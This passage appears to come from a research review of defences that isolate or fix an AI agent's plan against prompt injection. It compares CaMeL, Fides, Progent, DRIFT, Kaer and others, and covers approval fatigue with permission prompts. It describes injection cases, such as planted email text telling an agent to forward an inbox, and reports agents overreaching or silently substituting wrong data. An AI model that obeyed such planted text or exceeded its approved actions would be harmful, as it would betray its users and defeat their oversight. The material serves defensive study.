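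The agents without isolation could change their plans, but their planners could also read the data, so the comparison does not measure the effect of commitment alone. Still, most of the isolated agents' failures came from committing to a program too early. Sometimes only a result showed that another action was needed, and the program had no branch for it.

Other failures produced no error. A specialist that could not find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The orchestrator's program then used the wrong data without detecting the substitution, much as the fixed plan in the office example did not account for Ana's absence.

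### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

An agent that operates a computer through its screen has no fixed output formats to rely on, and a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adapts CaMeL to such agents. In this study, mentioned earlier, a planner writes a whole program without seeing the screen.

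The planner has to follow a routine called Observe-Verify-Act. At each stage, the program asks the quarantined model to describe the screen, then checks whether the description matches a specific expectation, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It chooses a branch based on the result and only then clicks or types. The planner's instructions also include advice for common situations, such as closing cookie banners, checking whether a browser is open and recovering from a failed click.

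The resulting programs are long. The table compares them with programs for AgentDojo and with programs written for the same computer tasks without the routine.

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, without the routine | Computer tasks, with the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in the longest programs are fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they matter a great deal. On 60 tasks, the agent solved 4 in a single attempt without the routine and 25 with it. Without the routine, programs often had no fallback, so one mistake led to another.

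One of the tasks shows why the planner needs so many fallbacks. The user asks the agent to "browse the natural products database". The browser is already open at drugs.com, but the planner doesn't have that information, so it tends to leave the site and look for a natural products database from its training data. The right page is on drugs.com, under a list of drug categories, but searching the site for "natural products" does not bring up a link with those words in its title.

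### How much of the success survived

The researchers report that the design retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first ran Claude without any defence on OSWorld, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. It solved 109 tasks, not counting 30 that the benchmark cannot check automatically and counts as successes by default. They then ran the isolated agent on those 109 tasks. It solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts and 31 (28%) in a single attempt.

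| Tasks | Model that reads the screen | No isolation, one attempt | Isolated, one attempt | Isolated, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by undefended Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 of 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 in five attempts (57%) |
| Solved by undefended OpenCUA | OpenCUA-32B | 76 of 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 in five attempts (63%) |
| Solved by undefended UI-TARS | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 of 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 in five attempts (65%) |
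| All of OSWorld | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 90 of 369 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 in three attempts (29.0%) |

The single-attempt figure of 28% is a fairer comparison than 57%, but it probably exaggerates the loss. The undefended agent's perfect score comes from the way the researchers chose the tasks. The agent would probably fail some of them on a second run, because these agents are inconsistent. The selection also leaves out every task that only the isolated agent could solve.

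The last row avoids this problem because it covers the whole benchmark. UI-TARS is a small model, and the researchers report that isolation improved such models by up to 19%. That is the relative increase from 24.4% with one attempt and no isolation to 29.0% with three attempts and isolation. With one attempt each, isolation lowered the success rate from 24.4% to 22.0%. Excluding the 30 tasks counted as successes by default, the rates are 17.7% and 15.0%.

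A loss of two or three points is surprisingly small given that UI-TARS repeated only 42% of its earlier successes. The isolated agent must have made up for many of its failures by solving tasks that the undefended agent had missed. A much larger model wrote the isolated agent's plans, while the undefended UI-TARS planned for itself, so the small drop combines a loss from isolation with a gain from a better planner. The gain would presumably be smaller for Claude, which was already a strong planner. The researchers did not run the isolated Claude agent on the whole benchmark, so its overall loss is unknown.

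The 15-step limit also lowered the performance of the undefended agents. Claude's success rate, including the 30 default successes, was 37.7% with 15 steps, compared with a published 58.1% with 50. A user who would normally allow 50 steps could lose more performance by switching to the isolated design.

### Better planners and more attempts

Once the planner was isolated, the choice of model for reading the screen made little difference. Given five attempts at each of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, the isolated agent succeeded on 65.0% with UI-TARS as the reader, 66.7% with OpenCUA and 68.3% with Claude. In a single attempt, the small UI-TARS model did slightly better than the other two.

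The choice of planner mattered much more. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, using UI-TARS to read the screen each time. In five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 tasks and Grok-4 solved 10, while the other seven solved between 4 and 6. Weaker planners left out fallbacks or had no reliable strategy for navigating a complicated application.

GPT-5's lead came from its later attempts. It solved only 3 tasks on its first attempt, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 5. Gemini 3 Pro then solved only one more task in four more attempts, because it kept writing very similar plans. The ranking is uncertain with so few tasks, but it suggests that a planner that cannot see the screen benefits from varying its plans between attempts.

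More attempts also helped Claude, but less than they would have if every attempt at each of the 109 tasks had an independent 28% chance of success. Five attempts would then have solved 81% of the tasks. They solved 57%, and twenty attempts solved about 73%. Some tasks seem to require a step that the planner rarely or never generates.

The planner does not learn from failed runs, so it can write all its plans at once. The researchers suggest combining them into one larger program or choosing the best plan. But the five-attempt scores assume that the best plan is always chosen, and the agent would need a way to undo failed attempts, as with search on ALFWorld.

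The researchers conclude that many computer tasks depend less on immediate reactions than people had assumed. They expect isolated agents to improve as planners improve. This is consistent with the multi-agent study, where stronger models had smaller losses. The newest planner they tested was Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Choosing each step without seeing the last result

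An agent can isolate its planner from untrusted data without writing the whole plan at the start. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides, a system in which the planner chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

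Fides can limit the answer to a form such as yes or no. A policy may then allow the planner to act on it, since an attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can hardly use it to plant an instruction. The planner can also see trusted results directly, so Fides hides less from the planner than CaMeL.

On AgentDojo, with security policies switched off, these mechanisms lowered task success by only 6.3% compared with an ordinary reactive agent. With policies switched on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. The policies forbid the ordinary agent from taking any consequential action once it has read an untrusted email, but Fides can continue because its planner has not read the email.

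Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides to computer use. A planner that saw no results could not respond to the screen, so they let it see the answers to yes-or-no checks. With enough checks, a planner could in principle reconstruct the whole screen, so they limited how many actions it could take and how many times it could reuse each variable.

Fides solved 20 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in one attempt and 40 within five. CaMeL, which fixed its whole program in advance, solved 25 in one attempt and 39 within five. These differences are small enough to be chance. Fides's ability to choose its next step later seems to have helped little when the planner could see only yes-or-no answers. Much of the loss from isolation may therefore come from the planner not seeing the screen, rather than from committing early.

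On 17 tasks, CaMeL, which fixes its plan before acting, used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides, which chooses one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planner again at every step. The defended agents had up to five attempts per task, so the overhead of a single attempt may be smaller.

At the providers' prices, CaMeL cost about $0.32 per task and Fides about $4.47. The researchers ran UI-TARS on their own hardware and counted it as free. Writing the plans accounted for 72% of CaMeL's cost, and about half of the steps in a typical plan were fallbacks that the agent never used.

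## Do burdensome controls lead people to switch them off?

A security control works only while people leave it on. If a fixed plan makes an agent tiresome to use, its users may remove the restriction and lose the protection that justified the lower task success. The argument has four steps:

1. A fixed plan meets something the planner did not foresee.
2. The agent stops, or asks a person what to do.
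3. The interruptions add up.
4. The person begins to approve requests without reading them, or turns the check off.

The benchmarks described so far support the first step, but the second depends on the design. Most of those agents had nobody to ask, so they failed, and some carried on with the wrong data. Good evidence shows that people approve many requests carelessly and that many people turn the requests off, but it comes from agents that ask permission for single actions and can otherwise change their plans freely. None of the studies below counted the interruptions that a fixed plan causes or tracked whether its users gave it up.

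### Approving without reading

Claude Code can show a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying attention to what they approve.

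A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading, because most commands are routine. If 97% of commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and count how many users notice it.

Anthropic tested how often people stop dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped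 943.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, though testers who answered fifty prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failures, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or taken less care in a test environment where they had nothing to lose.

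Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it published these figures to explain why the automated check was becoming the default. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and said the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

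People seem to catch more of an agent's mistakes when supervision is their main task. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the actions were different, but a programmer in the middle of a task has a reason to approve actions without checking them that Yan's participants probably lacked.

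Another group in that experiment set four standing rules before the day began. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, note that this group mostly chose "ask", which put the decisions off until the agent acted. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. In the initial sample, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The 67% covers only the actions that the rules passed on to them, so it does not show that writing rules made people more careless. The group's results do suggest that people find it hard to decide in advance about cases they haven't seen.

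University researchers have found similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the reason, because the figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not.

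Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. Deadlines also mattered, and one interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they read none of it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what people want, because it may reflect only habit or haste.

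Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and neither shows that the number of requests causes the carelessness. Wu and colleagues list that idea as a hypothesis for future research.

### Turning the prompts off

By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at least once bypassed the prompts or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. The share of interactive sessions that began with the prompts off, 25%, is a better measure of habit. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written standing permissions for some commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

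Fatigue is one likely reason people switch controls off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. It attributes the use of automatic approval to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files. The count does not show that turning prompts off causes more incidents. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin without prompts, although the reports may not represent the same users or tools.

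People may also turn approval prompts off because they have come to trust the agent or prefer to supervise it differently. Wu and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic data in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Someone who does this instead of approving each action is still overseeing the agent, though perhaps more or less effectively.

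Whether people switch a control off also depends on the alternatives. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to answering prompts was an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. If a product offers only constant prompts or none, some people will choose none even though they would have accepted something in between.

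People sometimes welcome interruptions. Zhou and colleagues, in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), compared confirming an agent's work at chosen points during a task with confirming it only at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the checks during the task, and 77% disagreed that these checks disrupted their work. The checks saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early, because the person could correct it before later steps depended on it. For trivial tasks, some participants still preferred a single check at the end. The experiment was too short to show whether people would feel the same after months of use, but it suggests that the timing and usefulness of questions matter as well as their number.

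### What the rejected plans suggest

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. People evidently read the plans, or at least enough of them to object. The rejections also suggest that the first plan is often not what the person wants, so an agent that committed to its first plan without showing it to anyone would often do the wrong task, even if every step worked.

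The two rates come from different situations, however. People may ask for plans mainly when a task is large or unclear, so there is more to object to. They also see far fewer plans than prompts, and might read plans less carefully if they saw them as often. Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans contained errors and how many the user just wanted to refine.

Developers' reasons for intervening also suggest that they care more about the direction of the work than about most single commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Among those who had stopped an agent for changing more than they asked, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

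In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian list approval of a whole plan among the ways to reduce fatigue, because it replaces approval of each step. Approving a plan can therefore reduce the number of interruptions, which is the opposite of what the four-step argument predicts.

Whether a fixed plan is more tiresome than step-by-step approval depends on how often the plan fails. Suppose a task has twenty steps, and reviewing a plan takes as much effort as answering five prompts. If the agent asks before every step, the person answers twenty prompts. If the agent follows a fixed plan, the person reviews it at the start and reviews a new plan after every surprise. With one surprise, the person reviews two plans, which takes as much effort as answering ten prompts. With three surprises, the two methods take equal effort, and with more than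 three, the fixed plan takes more.

An agent that shows its plan once and may then revise it without asking needs only five units of effort however many surprises occur, so the fixed plan can never be less work. But its user gives up control over the revisions, and other people may already be relying on the original plan. An agent that asks again only about material changes would fall between the two.

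### Can people spot a bad plan?

Reading a plan helps only if the reader can tell whether it will work. In the study by Oota and colleagues, a language model was poor at this. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people often are too. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six simulated errands. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had known flaws.

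Participants were divided into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could correct each action during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Nobody could change the plan once execution had begun. The table shows how often each errand succeeded.

| Errand | Starting plan | Neither | Corrects actions | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
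| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Editing the plan clearly affected only two errands, raising success on the currency exchange and lowering it on the alarm. Overall, editing made plans slightly worse. It lowered the average quality of each of the three plans that were correct to begin with, from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details that the assistant needed.

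Most participants also trusted the flawed plans. For each flawed plan, between 79% and 97% of those who could not edit it believed it would lead to the right outcome. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look reliable. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

In the currency errand, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. A person who noticed the missing transaction during execution could not add a step, so everyone who could not edit the plan failed, whether or not they could correct actions. In the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error, but correcting actions raised success from 6% to 23%.

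Editing plans also increased participants' mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and made them less confident in the plans. If reviewing every plan takes this much work and brings so little improvement, people have a reason to stop doing it carefully. The experiment was too short to show whether they would.

The results may understate how well people can spot bad plans for their own work. The flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule that participants had just learned from a tutorial, and no real money was at stake. A developer who knows a project well may spot a bad plan more easily, and the 39% rejection rate is consistent with this. But a person can reject plans often and still miss the ones that will fail.

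### Workarounds in hospitals and offices

Hospital barcode systems are a closer parallel to a rigid plan that meets a surprise. In many hospitals, a nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose, and the software checks both against the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined these systems at five American hospitals through observation, interviews, meetings and computer records. It identified 31 causes of workarounds and 15 types, such as giving a medicine without scanning the wristband.

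In one month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the medicine check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. An override leaves the system on, but the nurse gives the medicine without a confirming scan.

The recorded reasons suggest that most nurses were not simply avoiding effort. Of 31,772 overrides of the medicine check, about 77% had a general reason such as "the barcode would not scan", and another 16% involved a missing or unreadable barcode. Nurses said that scanning was slower or harder than another method in only 35 cases. For patient checks, 60% of overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband and 22% involved equipment failures such as flat batteries. Nurses chose or wrote these reasons themselves, so they may have under-reported haste. In interviews, some described the system as slow or cumbersome.

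Nurses overrode some checks because the software didn't allow for the situation they faced. For example, the pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the system would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram tablet. The dose was right, but the nurse had to override the check, just as they would have done to give a wrong dose. When a control often blocks correct actions, people get used to overriding it, and supervisors can no longer learn much from an override about whether something is wrong.

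These problems have persisted. In a later study at a Norwegian hospital, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and found departures from the barcode policy in more than half of the observations. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, still lists limited flexibility among the barriers to using the systems properly.

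Office workers make a similar trade-off with security rules. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow the rules. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits to themselves and to the company. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a point, after which compliance falls, and that an organisation should use this limited willingness on the rules that matter most. *Comply or die is dead*, a later study of 126 employees, found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules seemed to conflict with productive work.

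If agents draw on the same budget, the burden of a fixed plan could also affect other controls. A person who has already reviewed four revised plans may pay less attention to a request to send a payment. The interviews explain why this might happen, but they do not measure the budget's size or how quickly a given control uses it up.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign people to agents that use the same model and tools but differ in their freedom to change the plan. One agent would ask for approval of a new plan whenever the old one failed, another would show its first plan and then revise it without asking, and a third would ask before every action. Without random assignment, people who dislike interruptions would choose the agents that interrupt least, and the comparison could not separate their habits from the effects of the design.

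The participants would need to use the agents for their own work for several weeks, since a habit may take longer than a single session to form, and they would need to be free to change the settings. The researchers would record how often each agent interrupted, how long people spent reading, and when they loosened or removed a control. The researchers could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous steps, as Anthropic did, to measure whether people still checked steps before approving them. They should also vary how often unexpected events disrupt the plan because, if the argument is right, people will abandon a fixed plan sooner when it fails more often.

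Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 25% of people turned the control off with one agent and 35% with another, the researchers would need about 325 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to record what people switched to, since moving to an automated check is very different from removing all the checks.

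## Which designs keep the benefits of a plan at a lower cost?

Some designs keep part of the commitment, falling between a plan that can never change and no plan at all. An agent can run a fixed program and react only when a step fails, or it can fix limits on its actions and choose its steps freely within them. It can also plan in stages, or revise its plan only when stated conditions are met. Any agent that revises its plan after reading outside data gives up some protection against prompt injection, and experiments on two of these designs show roughly how much.

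### A program with a fallback

*ACTIONENGINE* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that can plan a whole task in advance because it has a map of the website. A crawler builds the map before any task arrives, recording the site's page types, the operations each type offers and where each operation leads. Two forum pages with different posts count as one page type, which keeps the map small.

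For each task, a model uses the map to write a program, usually in a single planning call. Suppose the user wants to know how many unpopular comments the latest poster in a forum has made. The program opens the forum, sorts the posts by date, opens the first one, goes to the author's comments and counts those with negative votes. Ordinary software adds any missing navigation steps and runs the program. The program may call a model to interpret text, but that model doesn't choose the steps.

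If a step fails, a reactive component checks the page and repairs the step, or rewrites part of the program if necessary. These changes don't need a person's approval. The agent also saves corrections to its map for later tasks.

The table compares ActionEngine with two reactive agents on 655 WebArena tasks. All three used Claude Opus 4.6.

| | AgentOccam | Claude Code | ActionEngine |
|---|---|---|---|
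| Tasks solved | 56.8% | 82.7% | 91.2% |
| Average time per task | 787 seconds | 87 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $0.34 | $0.40 | $0.05 |

Zhong and colleagues switched the fallback off for this test, so the 91.2% comes from programs that could not change during a run. They had used the fallback in an earlier warm-up, where the agent practised one task of each type and corrected its map. With the uncorrected map, success was 73.1%. The result shows that a planner with good knowledge of a site can write most programs without seeing the pages first. Claude Code's lower score isn't evidence that reacting is worse than planning, because Claude Code had neither a map nor practice.

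That knowledge costs $12 to $37 per site, and the savings from cheaper runs cover this after 39 to 101 tasks, not counting the warm-up. About 22 of the 58 or so remaining failures involved searches, where the planner had to choose the search terms before seeing any results. The fallback might not have helped with these, because a search that returns the wrong results doesn't produce an error.

Otani and colleagues suggest that full plans looked brittle in earlier studies partly because the agents had no way to recover from errors. A fallback lets the agent recover, but it weakens the plan's protection against prompt injection, because a model that can choose actions then reads the page. An attacker who can make a step fail could therefore choose when the fallback runs. If the agent saved a corrupted correction to its map, the damage could also spread to later tasks.

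### Limits instead of steps

An agent can also commit to limits on what it may do and leave the steps open. The limits might cover which tools it may use, whom it may write to, what data it may read and how much it may spend.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses such limits as rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against them. In its main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, so the agent can't settle on a full plan before reading the email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes rules for three more tools. This widens the limits and therefore needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, which takes effect automatically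 because it narrows the limits. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding it would require another tool, which the approver can refuse to allow.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in the share of tasks solved. Only 6% of the updates to the rules needed approval. The approver in this test accepted every request, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rate came from the rules themselves and from the model's tendency not to add dangerous ones. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

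*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may cause Progent's updates to loosen the limits, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. The first risk depends on whether the approver pays attention, and people often stop paying attention after many requests.

Limits also cannot stop an attack that stays within them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a hotel description with hidden instructions to book an expensive suite, or to always book that hotel. A spending limit would block the suite but not an ordinary room at the attacker's hotel.

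*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines limits with a plan. Before reading any outside data, a planner lists the tool calls the task should need and the arguments each should have. The agent may always depart from the list to use tools that only read data. If it departs from the list to use a tool that changes data or contacts someone, a model checks whether the call fits the user's request, and the agent asks the user if it does not. Another component removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the results enter the agent's memory.

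The researchers added these parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and tested each version on AgentDojo.

| Version | Tasks solved, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change after a check | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with suspicious instructions removed | 57.3% | 1.4% |

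The second and third rows come close to directly measuring how much capability agents lose by committing to a plan. Forbidding changes to the plan lowered the task success rate by 15.3 points, to 74% of the rate with a changeable plan. Allowing changes raised the success rate of attacks by 3.3 points. The fixed plan did about as well as the changeable one on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on tasks of three or more.

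Removing suspicious instructions more than made up for the lost security in this test, but it relies on a model to recognise them. Attacks designed to fool that model succeeded only slightly more often, about 2% of the time. Letting the agent use reading tools freely may be another weakness, since it can leak private data by including it in a web address it opens.

DRIFT and Progent both did poorly on AgentDyn, the benchmark where every task requires a change of plan, although DRIFT had the best balance of success and security among the defences tested. In both systems, a person can review the limits in advance but cannot know exactly what the agent will do. The agent still calls a model at every step, so it loses most of the savings a plan would bring. DRIFT used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

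### Planning one stage at a time

An agent that plans in stages writes only the steps it can foresee from what it has already observed. It carries them out, looks at the result and plans the next stage. The steps are fixed within a stage, but once the agent finishes a stage, it needs no further authorisation to make a new plan.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, tested an agent on small computer tasks using PaLM 2, now a very old model. The agent planned every action it could take on the current screen, such as ticking a set of boxes, and carried them all out before planning again. On tasks with at least seven actions on one screen, its successful first attempts needed 76% to 90% fewer planning calls than step-by-step planning would have.

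The agent that planned in stages succeeded on its first attempt 95.3% of the time on 16 single-screen tasks, compared with 96.1% for an agent that planned each action separately and had worked examples to follow. On 11 tasks that covered several screens, the staged agent succeeded 73.5% of the time and the step-by-step agent 85.8%. The step-by-step agent could also read parts of some pages before they appeared on screen, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planning in stages alone. Crowded screens lowered the success rate in a task about social media posts, from 80% with fewer than ten posts to 40% with ten or more, in 20 runs of each.

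*LePlanner* (2026) uses the same approach for simulated control tasks. The robot experiments showed that shorter stages aren't always better. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), agents that observed their surroundings after every action did about as well on one set of simulated tasks as agents that completed a short sequence of actions before observing again, but they did much worse on another set. The researchers could not explain the difference.

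Planning in stages saves model calls and lets a person review each stage, though not the whole task in advance. It offers little protection against prompt injection, because the planner reads each screen before deciding what to do there. Planted text that appears during a stage cannot change that stage but can influence the next one. Hiding outside data from the planner, as two-model isolation does, would restore some protection but also hide much of what the agent stopped to look at.

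### Revising only when something goes wrong

In the last design, the agent keeps the whole plan until a specified event occurs. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied agents, lists failures, drift from the plan and safety signals as possible triggers. A controller then determines whether each trigger justifies calling the planner again.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a team of agents, one of which may be malicious. An agent that fails at its part of the task can report the reason to the planner only by choosing from a fixed list, such as "input artifact absent" or "information not found". The planner sees none of the agent's own words. It can repair the unfinished part of the plan in seven ways, such as rerunning a step, giving it to another agent or adding a step before it. The system asks the user only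 if the repair needs a capability they have not already approved.

The researchers tested Kaer on 14 tasks that each contained an obstacle the planner could not foresee. They compared it with Magentic-One, which replans freely after every step, and ControlValve, which sets rules for the agents before the task starts. They also tested a version of Kaer in which agents could explain failures in their own words. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved when there was no attack, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

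| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 35.0% | 78.6% / 47.8% | 84.3% / 50.1% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 69.8% | 34.3% / 80.4% | 54.3% / 78.7% |
| Kaer, with free explanations | 74.3% / 75.7% | 60.0% / 76.3% | 51.4% / 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% / 92.3% | 65.7% / 88.0% | 41.4% / 79.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, free explanations raised the success rate by 10 percentage points but lowered the share of attacks blocked by 16.6 points. The gain amounts to only seven of 70 runs, and with Terra, success was slightly lower when explanations were free. The loss of security is better supported, because it appeared with all three models and each figure comes from 820 attacks.

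Kaer solved far fewer tasks than Magentic-One, partly because the fixed list cannot convey facts that agents discover along the way. An agent can report that information is missing, but it can't tell the planner where it saw a reference to the right database. These tasks were also designed to require replanning, so the loss should be smaller in ordinary work.

Some failures never triggered a repair. In one task, the user wanted a summary of a month's complaints, which were split between a mailbox and a database. The plan did not cover both, but every step succeeded, so the agent returned an incomplete summary. Mallick and colleagues added a model that checks each result reported as a success. With DeepSeek, this raised successful runs from 29 to 38 out of 70. When the malicious agent always claimed success, the check also raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% with both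 GPT models. The checking model can only choose reasons from the same list, so an attacker who fools it gains no new way to influence the planner.

### What counts as a material change?

If the agent asks again only about material changes, someone has to define "material". Progent has a precise definition. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A change to new rules P′ needs no approval if

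A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Software can check this without relying on a model's judgement.

This definition depends on how well the original limits were set. If they let the agent move a meeting to any date, it can postpone the meeting by a month without asking. The definition also misses omissions, since an agent that skips a promised email does nothing forbidden. In the Kaer experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, ControlValve blocked nearly all attempts to make agents run a planted script. But attacks that removed a necessary agent succeeded 80% of the time, and attacks that ended the task early succeeded 59% of the time, because ControlValve's rules did not cover missing steps.

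Under a broader definition, a change would be material if it altered any recorded detail of what the person approved, such as the date, the people attending, the price or who will be told, even if the agent used the same tools. This would catch the month's delay and the missing email. But it fails when nobody recorded a detail that mattered, or when software can't tell that a condition no longer holds. A model could judge whether the new plan still meets the person's intentions, as in DRIFT, but it might be wrong or be misled by planted text.

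The agent could also explain each change. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* instructs its agent to write the full plan at the start and later note what needs to change and why. This gives a reviewer a useful record, but planted text may have influenced the stated reason. If ordinary software compared the old and new dates, recipients and prices, the result would be harder to manipulate.

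### Moving the meeting

In the office example, the agent gets an error because the usual room is taken, but no error alerts it that Ana is away. Suppose Ana's calendar also contains a planted instruction to invite a stranger. The table shows how each design would probably respond.

| Design | The room is taken | Ana is away | The planted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a fallback | The error starts the fallback, which books another room | Fails unless the program has a model read the note about her absence | Cannot add an invitation unless the fallback starts and obeys it |
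| Limits on actions | The agent books another room if the limits allow it | The agent can pick a later date if it notices her absence and the limits allow it | Blocked if the limits name the people who may attend |
| Planning in stages | The agent checks which rooms are free before choosing one | The planner can see her absence before choosing a date | May add the invitation to the next stage |
| Revision on triggers | The error triggers a repair, with no need to ask if any free room will do | Fails unless a check of the results notices her absence, after which the agent asks about the new date | Cannot reach the planner if it receives only listed reasons |

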